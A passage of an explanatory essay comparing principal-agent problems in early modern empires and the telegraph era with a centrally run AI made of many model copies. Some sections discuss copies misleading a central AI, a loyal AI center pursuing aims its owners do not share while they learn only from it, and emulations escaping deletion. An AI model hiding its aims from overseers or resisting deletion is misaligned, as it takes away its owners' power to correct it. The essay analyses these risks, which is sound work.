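# Whether a centrally run AI escapes the principal-agent problems of distant imperial command

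## How distance weakened command in early modern empires

The principal-agent problem is the loss that a person or organization suffers when it relies on someone whose aims differ from its own and whom it cannot fully watch. The rulers and trading companies of early modern Europe (roughly 1500 to 1800) faced a severe form of it. Their governors, captains and merchants worked months away by ship, knew far more about local conditions than anyone at home, and often wanted to enrich themselves. Several writers now argue that an artificial intelligence made of many copies of one model, joined by fast digital links, would avoid this problem because the copies would be loyal and would receive orders at once.

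The AI considered here starts from a trained model, the kind of program behind chatbots and software agents. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the program responds to its input. An operator can load the same file of weights on a thousand machines and run a thousand copies at once. The copies share every weight, but each has its own task and its own context, meaning the instructions, messages and records it has been given. One copy might manage a port while another audits a bank. In a centrally run AI, one part, the center, sets goals and issues orders to the rest. The center may itself be a copy, with a context full of reports from the others. In the comparison with empires, the center corresponds to the king or the board of directors, and the copies in the field correspond to the governors. Whether humans could command such a center is a separate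 question.

### Principals and agents

A principal wants a task done and gives orders to an agent, who acts for the principal. When the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can earn more than it would otherwise take to hire them. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. The principal may also get less of what they wanted, which the economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, calls agency failure.

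Hidden information is whatever the agent knows and the principal does not, such as how many furs came into a trading post last winter. Hidden action is whatever the agent does out of the principal's sight, such as keeping some of those furs. Monitoring is anything the principal does to see more, such as auditing, searching, reading mail or paying informers. It costs money, and the principal usually needs another agent to do it.

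Superiors could seldom judge a distant manager by results alone. A small cargo one year might mean a hard winter, a rival trader upriver, or a manager hiding a private stock of goods. Hanson lists this kind of noise among the things that make agency problems harder, along with hidden actions and agents who can easily coordinate with each other. In an essay on what agency economics implies for AI risk, Tom Davidson and a co-author draw on the related finding that agents' rents grow as the task becomes more complex and opaque.

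### The Hudson's Bay Company and private trade

A chartered company was a private business with a ruler's grant of trading rights in some part of the world. Such companies also had quasi-official powers to govern the territories where they operated, according to Saldanha's Oxford case study. Charles II of England chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670, and a Committee of directors in London ran it. Its employees, known as servants, lived in a few coastal posts in what is now northern Canada, where they traded European goods for furs that Native hunters brought in. *Masters and Servants*, Stephen's 2006 history of the company's personnel, puts the overseas workforce at no more than 100 until the 1730s and at 180 in 1772.

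The Committee's lasting worry was private trade. A servant could swap brandy or cloth for skins on his own account, send them home among his belongings and keep the proceeds, while the Company paid for the ship, the post and his food. The directors were slow to decide how much of this to forbid. In 1672 they banned private trade in beaver. Early in 1674 they allowed a new governor to trade for himself in anything except beaver, and that May they banned private trade in all furs.

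Stephen's evidence shows them trying nearly every remedy that an economist would now recommend:

- **Bonds and forfeits.** Under a sample contract from the 1780s, a servant promised not to trade for himself "directly or indirectly" and to report anyone who did. If he broke his word he lost all the wages due to him and owed a further fixed sum on top of any damages. A bye-law of 1739 set the fine at three times the value of the goods.
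- **Oaths.** Servants swore fidelity. Some French recruits of 1685 were reluctant to do so, apparently because the oath ruled out private trade.
- **Inspection.** From 1680 the directors had parcels for the Bay examined and private letters to the men laid before the Committee. In 1682 they arranged for three customs officers to board a returning ship at Gravesend. At Albany, one of the posts, the chief factor (the officer in charge) searched men coming back from trapping before they entered the gates.
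- **Pay.** From 1700 servants could trap animals themselves and keep half of what the skins fetched in London. In 1770 the Committee ended these payments for officers and gave them higher salaries and a commission on the Company's own furs instead.

A rough calculation shows how these measures fit together. Suppose a laborer on £10 a year can make £5 from hidden skins but, if caught, loses the skins and two years' wages, the forfeit in surviving contracts of the late 1770s. He stands to gain £5 or lose £20, so on money alone the scheme stops being worthwhile if he thinks the chance of discovery is above one in five. Bonds and good wages increase the loss, while inspection and informers raise the chance of discovery. Legal trapping reduces the temptation, and an oath adds a non-financial deterrent.

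The Company could influence the character and social ties of its workforce through recruitment. It drew more and more of its servants from Orkney, a group of islands off northern Scotland. Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, treat the social structure of the posts as one of the Company's means of control, alongside contracts and inspection. They suggest that using Orkneymen may have eased tensions in small groups living at close quarters for years. Loyalty was not the only motive. They also point out that naval press gangs had made men scarce in London during the wars with France, and that the northern sailing route was safer. Stephen adds that Orkneymen would usually accept unequal wages for the same work.

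In *Managing the Manager*, Carlos and Nicholas (1993) built a numerical model of the Company's agency problem, calibrated it to the Company's experience, and concluded that the directors had control of their managers. The letters in Stephen's history make that conclusion seem a little generous. In 1738 a bundle of fox skins, labeled as a former factor's property and missing from the invoice, turned up in a cask of small furs at Moose, another post. In 1770 Humphrey Marten, the chief at Albany, thanked the Committee for its new pay scheme and confessed that he had put by 250 to 300 marten skins every year. He had trapped some of these himself, but evidently not all. The Committee relied on Marten to catch everybody else, and since he was keeping furs himself, the laborer's one-in-five risk looks a good deal smaller. The remedies probably kept private trade to a level the Company could survive.

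Geography helped too, because cargoes are easier to search when there is only one way out. Stephen notes that Hudson Bay offered few places to land or load illicit goods, whereas the captains of the Royal African Company, a contemporary English firm, could use the whole coast of West Africa and the West Indian islands.

The best remedy for desertion could depend on how a company treated private trade. *Agents with Principles* (Wezel and Ruef 2017) draws on records of more than half a million seafarers in the Dutch East India Company. Monitoring reduced desertion when the company kept private trade subordinate to its hierarchy, but social bonds did more to reduce it when the company put private trade above hierarchy.

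### How long messages took

A distant commander needs to know the command delay, which is the time from an event, through the report and the decision, to the arrival of the order. Most surviving figures measure only part of it. Laakso (2007), in *Across the Oceans*, a history of overseas mail, therefore uses what she calls an information circle, the time between sending a letter and getting an answer. This time depends on how fast the ships are and how often they sail.

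Her one-way times come partly from Kaukiainen's *Shrinking the world* (2001), which counted the days it took for news of ship arrivals abroad to reach London and appear in the shipping paper *Lloyd's List*. The essay *Manila and their agents in the court* gives a figure for how long a message and its reply took between Madrid and Manila, at the far end of the Spanish empire.

| Route | Period | Time | Source |
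|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid–Manila, there and back | 17th century | 3 to 5 years | *Manila and their agents in the court* |
| Calcutta to London, one way | 1820, shortest | 128 days | Laakso |
| Bombay to London, one way | 1820, shortest | 121 days | Laakso |
| Jamaica–Falmouth, one way | 1702–11, average | 43 days | Laakso |
| Jamaica–Falmouth, one way | 1795–97, average | 42 days | Laakso |
| New York to London, one way | 1820, shortest | 23 days | Laakso |

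The 1820 figures postdate the early modern period, but earlier mail was probably no faster. The Jamaica packets gained only about a day in almost a century. By Kaukiainen's estimate, dispatch times then fell on average to about a third of their 1820 level by 1860, before the long-distance telegraph took over. The New York figure also understates how slow Atlantic mail could be, because prevailing westerly winds could add several weeks to the voyage out.

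On Hudson Bay, the yearly shipping schedule delayed command more than the speed of the ships did. Letters left London once a year, in May or June, and left the Bay once a year, in late summer. George Geyer, who commanded the post at Port Nelson, asked in 1687 for permission to come home, and the Committee refused in a letter of June 1688. If something happened just after the ship left the Bay, almost a year would pass before a letter could report it, and the reply would take most of another year to arrive. The total delay was nearly two years, though the crossing took only a couple of months.

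Besides writing letters, Manila's authorities sent procurators, deputies with power of attorney, halfway round the world to plead at court in person. *L'empire du soleil couchant* (Gaudin, 2025), a study of communication between Manila, Mexico City and Madrid from 1565 to 1609, finds that it relied on a shifting collection of people and routes that had to keep adapting to distance, rather than on a real system.

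### Delay, overload and loyalty

At least three different things went wrong in distant command, and each could happen without the others. Disobedience by agents is therefore not a full explanation, though Carlos and Nicholas report that earlier historians offered much the same one, arguing that extreme time lags left chartered companies unable to control their managers.

Delay would weaken a ruler's command even if every agent were loyal, because orders arrive out of date. In 1681 the goods for barter ran low on Hudson Bay while hunters were waiting to sell furs to Governor John Nixon. Nobody in London could advise him before the hunters left. He let his men trade their own blankets and clothes for the furs. This looked very like the private trade that the Committee had banned, but it was sensible if the alternative was to turn the furs away. The Committee at first meant to keep the furs,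 then changed its mind and let some of the men reclaim at least part of them. Even a governor with no interests of his own would have had to make this choice without instructions.

Overload means the center cannot read and decide on everything that reaches it. The standard example is Philip II, who ruled Spain and its empire from 1556 to 1598. Marsden (1999), reviewing Geoffrey Parker's *The Grand Strategy of Philip II*, pictures the king in the Escorial, his palace and monastery near Madrid, poring over the business of territories on three continents. A notice in *Foreign Affairs*, quoted on the literary agency Greene & Heaton's page for the book, credits Parker with finding in Philip's reign "such supposedly modern phenomena as information overload." Faster couriers would not have solved this problem and might have made it worse by bringing more paper. An official can be overloaded even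 when all his correspondents live in the same city.

The principal-agent problem proper is one of loyalty, in which agents pursue their own ends, and it can arise without distance. Stephen cites an eighteenth-century handbook for apprentices by the novelist Samuel Richardson, which warned against letting an apprentice trade for himself. Even though he lived in his master's house, he might rob his master of profits and neglect the master's business for his own. Distance made such conduct harder to see and slower to punish, but it did not create the motive.

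Disloyalty does not always leave the principal worse off. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) maps 4,572 voyages of the English East India Company between 1601 and 1833. According to *Mutiny and Bounty* (2006), a summary of the paper in the magazine *Reason*, captains who broke official policy to trade for themselves explored new regions, made contacts and linked ports into a network far beyond anything the directors had planned. The perfect obedience the directors wanted would have produced a smaller network.

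Distinguishing delay, overload and disloyalty matters because they have different remedies. Faster ships shorten delays, while hiring more clerks or referring fewer questions upward reduces overload. Bonds, pay and searches address disloyalty, and the Hudson's Bay Company used all three even though its mail moved only once a year.

### A simple model of stale orders

Delay is the easiest of the three to put into numbers. Suppose that decisive changes, the kind that would make an order wrong, come at random at an average rate *r*, and that the command delay is *T*. Cut *T* into many short slices, *n* of them. The chance of a change in any one slice is about *rT/n*, so the chance of getting through all of them without a change is (1 − *rT/n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−*rT*). The chance that the order is out of date on arrival is therefore

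1 − e^(−*rT*).

If decisive changes happen once a month on average, a command delay of 180 days gives an *rT* of 6, and the order is stale more than 99% of the time. With a delay of one day, it is stale about 3% of the time. With a delay of a fifth of a second, a plausible time for a signal to cross the world and return, the chance that it is stale is less than one in ten million.

This formula is an illustration, not an estimate for any real empire. It assumes that an order is either right or useless and that the agent carries it out to the letter, which Nixon did not. It also spreads changes evenly over time, whereas wars and famines bring many at once. For the same average rate, bunched changes leave longer quiet periods, so fewer orders would become outdated than the formula implies, although those that did might be disastrously wrong.

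Even so, it shows that the risk of a stale order depends on the product of *r* and *T*, so a slow center can still govern matters that change slowly. If decisive changes come once in five years, an order that takes 180 days is stale only about 9% of the time. The Committee's rule against private furs still applied after a summer at sea, but instructions about what to do with the hunters at the gate were more likely to be out of date when they arrived.

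The delay *T* also includes the time a report waits to be read. If a signal takes a fifth of a second to arrive but the center takes a week to read the message, the delay is a week. With one decisive change a month, about one order in five would then be out of date when it arrives.

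## The argument that copies of one AI would have no such problem

Four writers make most of the case that an AI made of copies would escape these troubles, though none started from empires. Carl Shulman was thinking about software versions of human minds, Nick Bostrom about a race between AI projects, and Wei Dai and Dwarkesh Patel about firms. All four make a claim about loyalty, and Patel makes the boldest claims about the center's attention.

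### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that mimic a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An operator could copy one as easily as any other file. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. By sacrifice he mostly means accepting deletion. If an emulation works best when fresh, the operator saves it in that state, loads a copy for each short job, and deletes the copy afterwards. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

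The saved file also offers a way to secure loyalty. Every copy begins with whatever motives the file contains, so findings about one copy apply to every fresh copy. This makes copies worth examining very thoroughly, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software. The Hudson's Bay Company, by contrast, could infer little about its next chief factor from whatever it learned about Humphrey Marten, the chief factor who confessed to keeping marten skins.

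Copies would start to differ as they worked, and their values might change with their experiences. Shulman proposes that the operator delete each copy after a short period and load a fresh one from the same saved state. He imagines a government staffing "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force" this way, with perhaps one copy for every other resident. Two states that distrust each other could admit each other's inspectors, because regular resets would stop the inspectors from carrying home military secrets.

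Resetting a copy also erases what it has learned. If a king replaced his governor each week with last year's version of the same man, the governor would never drift, but he would not get to know the colony either. Shulman allows for new snapshots once a copy has picked up the information its task requires. But that copy would have had some time to change, so the old test results would no longer be enough to show how it would behave.

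Shulman calls the paper "a very brief sketch", and most of its claims are about what emulations could do. The abstract of his January 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the idea to intelligent programs in general.

### Bostrom's loyal parts

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses agency problems while asking whether one AI project could pull well ahead of its rivals. Human organizations become less efficient as they grow, partly because their members want different things. Bostrom suggests that an AI "might" avoid "a sizeable chunk" of this inefficiency, because its modules need not have preferences that conflict with those of the whole system. He calls this advantage "having perfectly loyal parts", a phrase that is stronger than his hedged claim.

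What Bostrom says about modules does not automatically carry over to copies. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on groups of cooperating AIs, distinguishes a single system, whose modules were trained together toward one objective, from a collective, whose members are each generally intelligent. The members cooperate because it suits their individual incentives, and even if they start out identical, they may still have goals "which push in different directions". The copies in the comparison with empires look more like members of a collective, since each has its own post and records.

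*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the third chapter of Bostrom's book, lists two advantages of digital minds that bear on copies: duplication could give them well-aligned goals, and some kinds could share memories. In Bostrom's example, a billion copies periodically pool their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. If that worked, resetting a copy would lose much less knowledge, because the other copies could keep what it had learned.

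### Dai on copies that can simply ask

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) applies the idea to companies and whole economies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Companies often gain from size, but they eventually stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Dai argues that if all the workers were AGIs trying to do what the chief executive wants, almost all internal coordination costs would disappear, including auditing, costly signals of good faith, and the principal-agent problem. Looking only at output, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not run everything.

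The reasoning rests on asymmetric information, which Dai illustrates with a monopolist who does not know what each buyer would pay. Suppose a product costs £2 to make, and one buyer would pay up to £10 for it and another up to £5. At a single price of £10 the seller makes £8 from one sale, and at £5 the seller makes £6 from two. The seller therefore charges £10, and the second sale, which would have created £3 of value, never happens. Asking the buyers would not help, because buyers who expect to be charged the price they name will name a low one.

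Dai says that copies with the same values "can just ask each other" for the truth. Marten would have lost his private stock of skins by answering honestly, but a copy that neither has nor wants such a stock would lose nothing.

Suppose a copy in the field knows the true state, *s*, and the center will choose an action, *a*. Both judge the result by the same measure, *U*(*a*, *s*), and the center picks whichever action is best if the report is true. A true report then leads to the action the copy itself would have chosen, and no false report can lead to a better one, so the copy has nothing to gain by lying.

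The result depends on two conditions. First, the center has to respond sensibly to the truth. A loyal lieutenant may play down a setback if he thinks his general will panic, and a copy that expected the center to misread its report might do the same. Second, the shared goal has to concern the same outcome. A thousand copies that each want their own post to look the most successful are rivals, even though their goals are worded identically. Shulman draws a related distinction between an emulation's concern for its own future copies and its concern for its "copy-siblings", the other copies made from the same original.

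Dai claimed only that copies would be much closer in values than different humans are, not that they would match perfectly. Copies of one AGI might also do better than Shulman's emulations, because they could specialize and "probably" stay aligned with the whole, whereas giving each job to the emulated person who is best at it would produce a workforce with mixed values. Dai was fairly confident about the economics but somewhat unsure whether value differences cause most coordination costs. Dai recalled that many intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

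### Patel's executive in every post

*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel 2025), an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives the fullest picture of a centrally run AI at work. Google has about 200,000 employees, more than its head, Sundar Pichai, can personally oversee. Patel imagines an AI Sundar whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. The copies plan every product, review every proposed code change and answer every customer's message. Only the number of chips available to run AI Sundar would limit how much it could attend to.

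Patel writes that inside such a firm there is "no principal-agent problem" of employees pursuing something other than the company's profit. He adds that no employees would lack the judgment to see what matters most, so his claim covers competence as well as loyalty. The king of Spain might have had an honest governor in Manila with poor judgment, and copying a good executive would solve that problem too.

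A "mega-Sundar" at the top learns from everything the copies see. It might do so through written summaries, edits to its weights, or the exchange of latent representations (the internal numbers a model computes as it works) without turning them into words. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". But one of the essay's notes suggests that firms may want their AIs to keep using discrete symbols, though not necessarily ordinary language, because having to fit a thought into a short message forces the sender to work out what matters. If the link loses nothing, the receiver has to do all of that work instead.

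Patel puts his confidence at 25% that the essay "roughly describes" how such firms will work, and labels the whole thing "shooting-the-shit".

### The argument in five steps

None of the four sets the argument out in full, but their claims fit together like this:

1. Links between copies are nearly instant, so reports and orders arrive while they are still useful.
2. The center's attention grows with its computing power, because it can run more copies of itself to read and decide.
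3. Copies of one model share the same goals.
4. Agents that share goals have no reason to deceive each other, so copies report honestly.
5. Therefore delay, overload and disloyalty all disappear.

Fast links address delay, extra computing power addresses overload, and the two premises about goals and honesty together address disloyalty. One premise can fail without the others, which may then partly compensate.

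| Premise that fails | What remains | What might still help |
|---|---|---|
| Links are nearly instant | Orders arrive out of date | Copies with the right goals can act without orders |
| Attention grows with computing power | Reports pile up unread | The center can leave more decisions to copies it trusts |
| Copies share goals | Copies work for their own ends | Spare attention makes it cheaper to watch them |
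| Shared goals produce honest reports | The center acts on misleading reports | The center can check the original records |

Shared goals seem to matter most, because they also reduce the effects of delay and overload. Having spare attention for monitoring is a weaker substitute for loyalty. If a center used copies to watch other copies, and whatever made one copy disloyal also affected the copy watching it, the center could end up with a watcher like Marten.

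The premise about attention is less simple than Patel makes it sound. Suppose that each of the 30,000 managers sends one report a day and that each report takes five minutes to read. That is 2,500 hours of reading a day, or about 104 copies working around the clock. If each copy writes a digest that also takes five minutes to read, the copy at the top needs almost nine hours to read them all. More chips allow more copies to read reports, but one copy still has to combine what they found, and each layer of digests leaves something out.

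This argument concerns copies of one model. While preparing a newsletter summary of Dai's post, Rohin Shah pointed out to Dai that the argument does not seem to hold for an economy of separate AI services, each optimized for its own task, where principal-agent problems would probably arise between the services. Dai agreed.

### When agents agree but still coordinate badly

Shah also questioned whether loyalty was the main difficulty. In his experience of large companies, the problem was that the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from his employer. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might be less efficient than letting people work from a partial picture, even if everyone were loyal.

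Dai replied that a company with fully aligned workers could use what Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model. Each division runs much like a separate company, while a chief executive looks for occasional gains from coordinating them. For example, divisions could charge each other efficient prices instead of the prices that maximize their own profits. Nobody needs to know the whole plan, so the difficulty of communicating it does not stop one AGI from running everything.

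Shah thought this might sacrifice some of the information that competition provides, since divisions of one firm survive or fail together. Dai answered that the firm could keep separate accounts and close a division whose losses outweighed its value to the rest of the firm. Shah had been picturing divisions with monopolies, which would leave the firm no alternative supplier, but he was not sure of that assumption. By then he had come to think that principal-agent problems were significantly larger than the other costs.

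Dai's answer works as a defense of large AI-run firms, but it gives weaker support to detailed central command. The center can delegate safely to loyal copies, but it still has to delegate, and a center that steps in only occasionally looks more like a holding company than like Patel's firm, in which everything flows "from a single coherent vision".

Hanson raised a more general doubt in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper, writing that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." Dai gave this remark as the main reason for remaining uncertain, but could not find where Hanson had explained what factors other than values affect coordination. Dai had asked him and received no answer.

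Agents with the same goals can still fail to coordinate. For example, two loyal captains who cannot contact each other might hear that two forts need relief. If each picks a fort at random, half the time both will sail to the same one. Two copies of an AI with the same weights and the same reports might do worse, because the reasoning that sends one to the northern fort could well send the other there too. A working link would prevent this, as would a rule, fixed in advance, that gives each copy a number and a fort.

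Most of Hanson's reply concerns the effort needed to keep values matched. He observes that species and human organizations often enforce loyalty in small groups but achieve much less of it in large ones. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Shulman's short-lived copies would avoid this but innovate less, since there may be no easy way to merge what many specialized copies have learned back into one mind.

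Hanson concedes that copies of one intensely trained emulation would find it easier to agree on values and so "can coordinate a bit better", but he sees no particular reason why that should lead to much more coordination on larger scales. His evidence from species and firms is not decisive, because neither could ever copy a trusted mind. But the difficulty of merging specialists does not depend on that evidence, and Bostrom assumes that someone has solved it when he describes copies pooling their memories every hour.

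### The problem moves to the owners

Patel makes one large exception to his claim about loyalty. He says the principal-agent problem would return in an "intensified" form between the AIs that run the firm and its outside shareholders. The AIs would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would still know, in his words, "roughly nothing".

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* avoids this problem by assuming that its AGIs are already trying to do what the chief executive, or some other single person, wants. Given that assumption, Dai can argue that the copies will not work against each other. But loyalty among the copies is no evidence that the assumption is true, because loyal copies would also help a center that wanted something its owners did not.

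Copies of one AI would also deprive the owners of a useful source of information. The Hudson's Bay directors could at least hope that one servant would inform on another. Bostrom lists among an AI's advantages that it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe into informing, and he notes that loyal parts would make long-range secret goals easier to pursue. Shareholders who wanted to know what the center was doing could ask only the center and its copies.

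Shareholders could still look at the results. Patel argues that even a very efficient firm needs profits and losses as an outside test of its plans, because a firm that grows too large may lose touch with the market. This test would help shareholders notice a failing center, but it would be less useful for detecting a profitable one that secretly kept some of the money, much as owners could not detect a dishonest factor from a cargo of furs alone.

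### Empires that lasted in spite of the delay

Imperial history also shows that distant rule can last despite slow communication and weak control over officials. Spain ruled the Philippines from Manila for more than three centuries, even though an exchange of letters with Madrid could take years. Spanish kings had only limited control over officials so far away, but that probably did little to help the people whom those officials taxed and conscripted. An AI might therefore be able to hold distant territory without first eliminating delay.

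How much delay an AI could tolerate would depend on what it needed its copies to do. A ruler who mainly wants to collect revenue and keep rivals out can leave nearly everything else to the governor. Patel's firm could not work that way, because its center is supposed to shape every product.

Shared doctrine may have partly made up for slow messages. A king who sent out a man of his own religion, with a similar education and hopes of advancement at the same court, had some idea how that man would handle a crisis, even if news of it arrived long after it was over. Copies of one model would presumably have far more in common than two Spanish noblemen did. The center could predict what a distant copy would do by giving another copy the same instructions and seeing what it decided.

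The center could predict a distant copy's decisions only as well as it knew the copy's situation. Even if the directors in London had shared all of Governor Nixon's aims, they would not have known about the hunters waiting to trade with him. Doctrine can also mean different things in different places. If two governors were told to restore order, one might negotiate and the other might hang people, both convinced that they were doing what the king wanted.

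Spain's slow central command could survive partly because its European rivals also sent their orders by sailing ship. An AI with poor communication links might not last long against an opponent with good ones.

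## What the telegraph did to imperial control

In the second half of the nineteenth century, the electric telegraph greatly reduced delay, one of the three troubles of distant command, while distant governors and envoys were still human. It therefore offers a historical test of the premise that nearly instant links keep reports and orders useful. Suppose a letter to a colony and its reply take two months, and that one decisive change again comes every month on average. By the formula for stale orders, about 86% of orders sent by letter would arrive out of date. If a telegraph message takes four hours each way and officials answer at once, the figure falls to about 1%. A government whose main problem was delay should have gained a great deal of control.

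### When the cables arrived

India was connected first, but the early service was poor. Headrick (2010), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, a history of communications in British India, dates the first working connection with London to 1865. It ran overland through the Ottoman Empire to a cable in the Persian Gulf, and the average message took more than six days. Few operators along the route knew English, so messages often arrived garbled, and bad weather and bandits interrupted the service. In 1870 the Eastern Telegraph Company laid a cable from Suez to Bombay that cut the time to six hours. By the end of the century most telegrams took one or two hours.

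Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, had a telegraph line from 1858 and a cable to India from 1859. Its governor first telegraphed London on 10 December 1865, and the message took six days. According to Fletcher's *Communicating Empire* (2012), a study of the telegraph in Ceylon's colonial government, a telegram took about four hours once the 1870 cable was working, while a letter took about a month.

The telegraph network reached Japan in 1870 and 1871. Until then, a British envoy there had waited more than four months for an answer from home (Nicholls 2009, *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century*). The envoys usually encoded their telegrams to keep them secret. Operators made more mistakes when copying the resulting nonsense words, and the clerks who decoded the messages made further mistakes.

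The Cape Colony, at the southern tip of Africa, was the last to get a cable link to London, when a line up the east coast opened around the end of 1879.

### What officials sent by wire

Fletcher read the telegrams themselves, whereas many historians had inferred the telegraph's political effects from its speed or had studied the cables and the companies that laid them. Working in archives in London and Colombo, he compared the telegrams with letters and memos from the same years to see what officials used each for. He looked first at routine correspondence between the governor and the Secretary of State for the Colonies, and then at three emergencies: a cholera epidemic in 1877–78, a riot in 1883 and a bank failure in 1884.

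Telegrams made up less than an eighth of the official correspondence. Most supplemented letters, either announcing something that a letter would explain or telling somebody to wait for one. In July 1875, for instance, the Secretary of State telegraphed the governor to make no judicial appointments until he heard by the next mail. The formal rules did not change either. The Colonial Office's published lists for 1867 and 1878 both allowed the governor to act first and report afterwards.

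These findings count against the idea that the telegraph took away governors' independence, but the volume of correspondence is a poor measure of power. A ten-word order to wait can matter more than a hundred letters. A governor who expects a refusal may also never make the proposal, leaving no record of that control in the archive. The unchanged rules are better evidence, although practice can change a great deal before anyone rewrites the rules.

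A bank failure in Ceylon shows a governor choosing what to telegraph to London. On 3 May 1884 the Oriental Bank Corporation, the larger of the two banks that issued the colony's paper money, stopped payment. Two days later the governor, Arthur Gordon, agreed that his government would guarantee its notes, worth 3.2 million rupees. He telegraphed London that day about the failure and the government's lost deposits, but did not mention the guarantee until 10 May. He explained that a telegram could not convey "anything like a full or just idea" of the danger, and that a few hours' delay would have been ruinous. Someone at the Colonial Office wrote in the margin, "Why did he conceal what he contemplated".

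Trade was nearly back to normal within five days, so Gordon may have been right to hurry. Fletcher suspects that Gordon was also protecting his freedom to decide. Both explanations fit the record. The Treasury and the governors of Ceylon, Hong Kong and the Straits Settlements exchanged 30 telegrams about the failure in the two weeks after it, so the telegraph link was neither broken nor forgotten.

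### Vetoes that arrived in time

Better evidence that the telegraph centralized power comes from Nicholls, who used Foreign Office files to compare three ministers, the envoys who headed the British mission in Japan. The first, Sir Rutherford Alcock, could communicate with London only by mail. In September 1864 he organized an international fleet to destroy the gun batteries that had closed the Shimonoseki Straits to shipping. The Foreign Secretary had already written to recall him and warn against military action, but the letters arrived after the battle. When the Foreign Secretary understood what had happened, he approved.

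Alcock's successor, Sir Harry Parkes, had access to a telegraph cable. In July 1875 he telegraphed that Russia and Japan were reported to be planning an attack on Korea, and he urged the navy to occupy Port Hamilton, a Korean harbor, immediately. The Foreign Office telegraphed the British representatives in Berlin and St Petersburg, who had heard of no such attack, and ordered Parkes to abandon his plan.

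Nicholls thinks Parkes would very likely have gone ahead if he had been out of reach, since he had helped to start the Second Opium War in much that way. This is a reasonable guess about his character, but Parkes did ask first, and an envoy determined to have his way could have kept quiet. Besides speeding up orders, fast communication let the Foreign Office check one agent's alarming story against two others before it had to decide.

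By the end of the century, some officials at home and abroad thought the telegraph had changed their work. Lord Salisbury, then both Prime Minister and Foreign Secretary, said of the Foreign Office in 1889 that "we positively exist by virtue of the telegraph". Envoys had once been free to interpret instructions they doubted broadly, but a later handbook by Sir Ernest Satow, minister in Tokyo from 1895 to 1900, advised them to telegraph for new ones.

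Yet Satow received hardly more guidance than Alcock had. When he asked Salisbury what line to take, Salisbury told him, in effect, to look after trade. Control moved to London only when Japan became important to British strategy. In the talks that led to the Anglo-Japanese Alliance of 1902, ministers and officials in London settled the terms, and Satow's successor mainly carried drafts back and forth. This was thirty years after the cable reached Japan. Nicholls concludes that a government must want to use its telegraph links as well as have them, and contrasts this with the historian David Paull Nickles's view that the telegraph devastated diplomats' independence. Their disagreement is partly about timing, because by 1902 the Japanese case looks much as Nickles would expect.

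### Who else used the wires

The telegraph strengthened British commanders in India before it did much for London. News of the 1857 rebellion took forty days to reach London, but Headrick describes the partly built lines inside India as indispensable to the officers who crushed it. According to Fletcher's summary of his work, however, Deep Kanta Lahiri Choudhury found that the network then linked only the most important northern cities and was of little use for surveillance.

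The government could not afford to keep the lines to itself, so it opened them to the public for a fee, and its opponents soon began using them. From 1905, news of a boycott of British goods in Bengal spread across India by mail and telegraph. In 1908 telegraph workers used the wires to spread their own strike through India and Burma. Later the leaders of the independence movement kept in touch with their regional offices by telegram and letter. Headrick concludes that the communications the British had built to make their rule permanent undermined it instead. He does not try to separate the effect of the telegraph from those of the railways, the post and the press, so it is uncertain how much the telegraph contributed.

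Public access to the telegraph could also help a ruler watch his own officials. In March 1886 two traders in Trincomalee, on the coast of Ceylon, telegraphed the governor that a local British official was throwing their goods into the street and having people horsewhipped to enforce a rule against shop awnings. Fletcher notes that they could hardly have gone over the official's head by letter, because etiquette would have sent their complaint through the governor's subordinates. The governor received the telegram within a day or so and told his deputy to ask for the facts. The telegram gave him a source of information that the official did not control. It also helped the traders put pressure on him, since they had shut the shops on which the town's Europeans relied and would not reopen them until he acted.

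### Bartle Frere and the Zulu War

*The Agency Problem of Empire*, Hill's working paper on how the Colonial Office controlled its governors, uses Sir Bartle Frere as its leading example of an agent out of control. Frere was governor of the Cape and High Commissioner for southern Africa. On 11 December 1878 his representatives gave the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, an ultimatum. Its main demand, according to South African History Online's *11 December 1878*, was that Cetshwayo disband his army. British troops invaded on 11 January 1879. Later that month a Zulu army destroyed most of a British force of about 1,200. The war cost Britain £4.9 million.

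The government in London had not wanted war with the Zulus. According to The Herald, ministers thought eastern Europe and India were more pressing. Frere ignored instructions to seek a diplomatic settlement, according to History News Network's *Zulu War*.

Frere had repeatedly asked for a telegraph to London but had none, according to History Today's *Sir Bartle Frere and the Anglo-Zulu War of 1879*. Telegrams from the Cape went by mail ship to Madeira, off northwest Africa, and only then by wire. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the Colonial Secretary, told Parliament that one Frere sent on 5 November reached the Colonial Office on 23 November (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 March 1879 vol 244 c1852*). He said he had not telegraphed a reply because a letter of 21 November had practically answered Frere already, and a telegram to Madeira could not have caught an earlier ship than the one carrying the letter.

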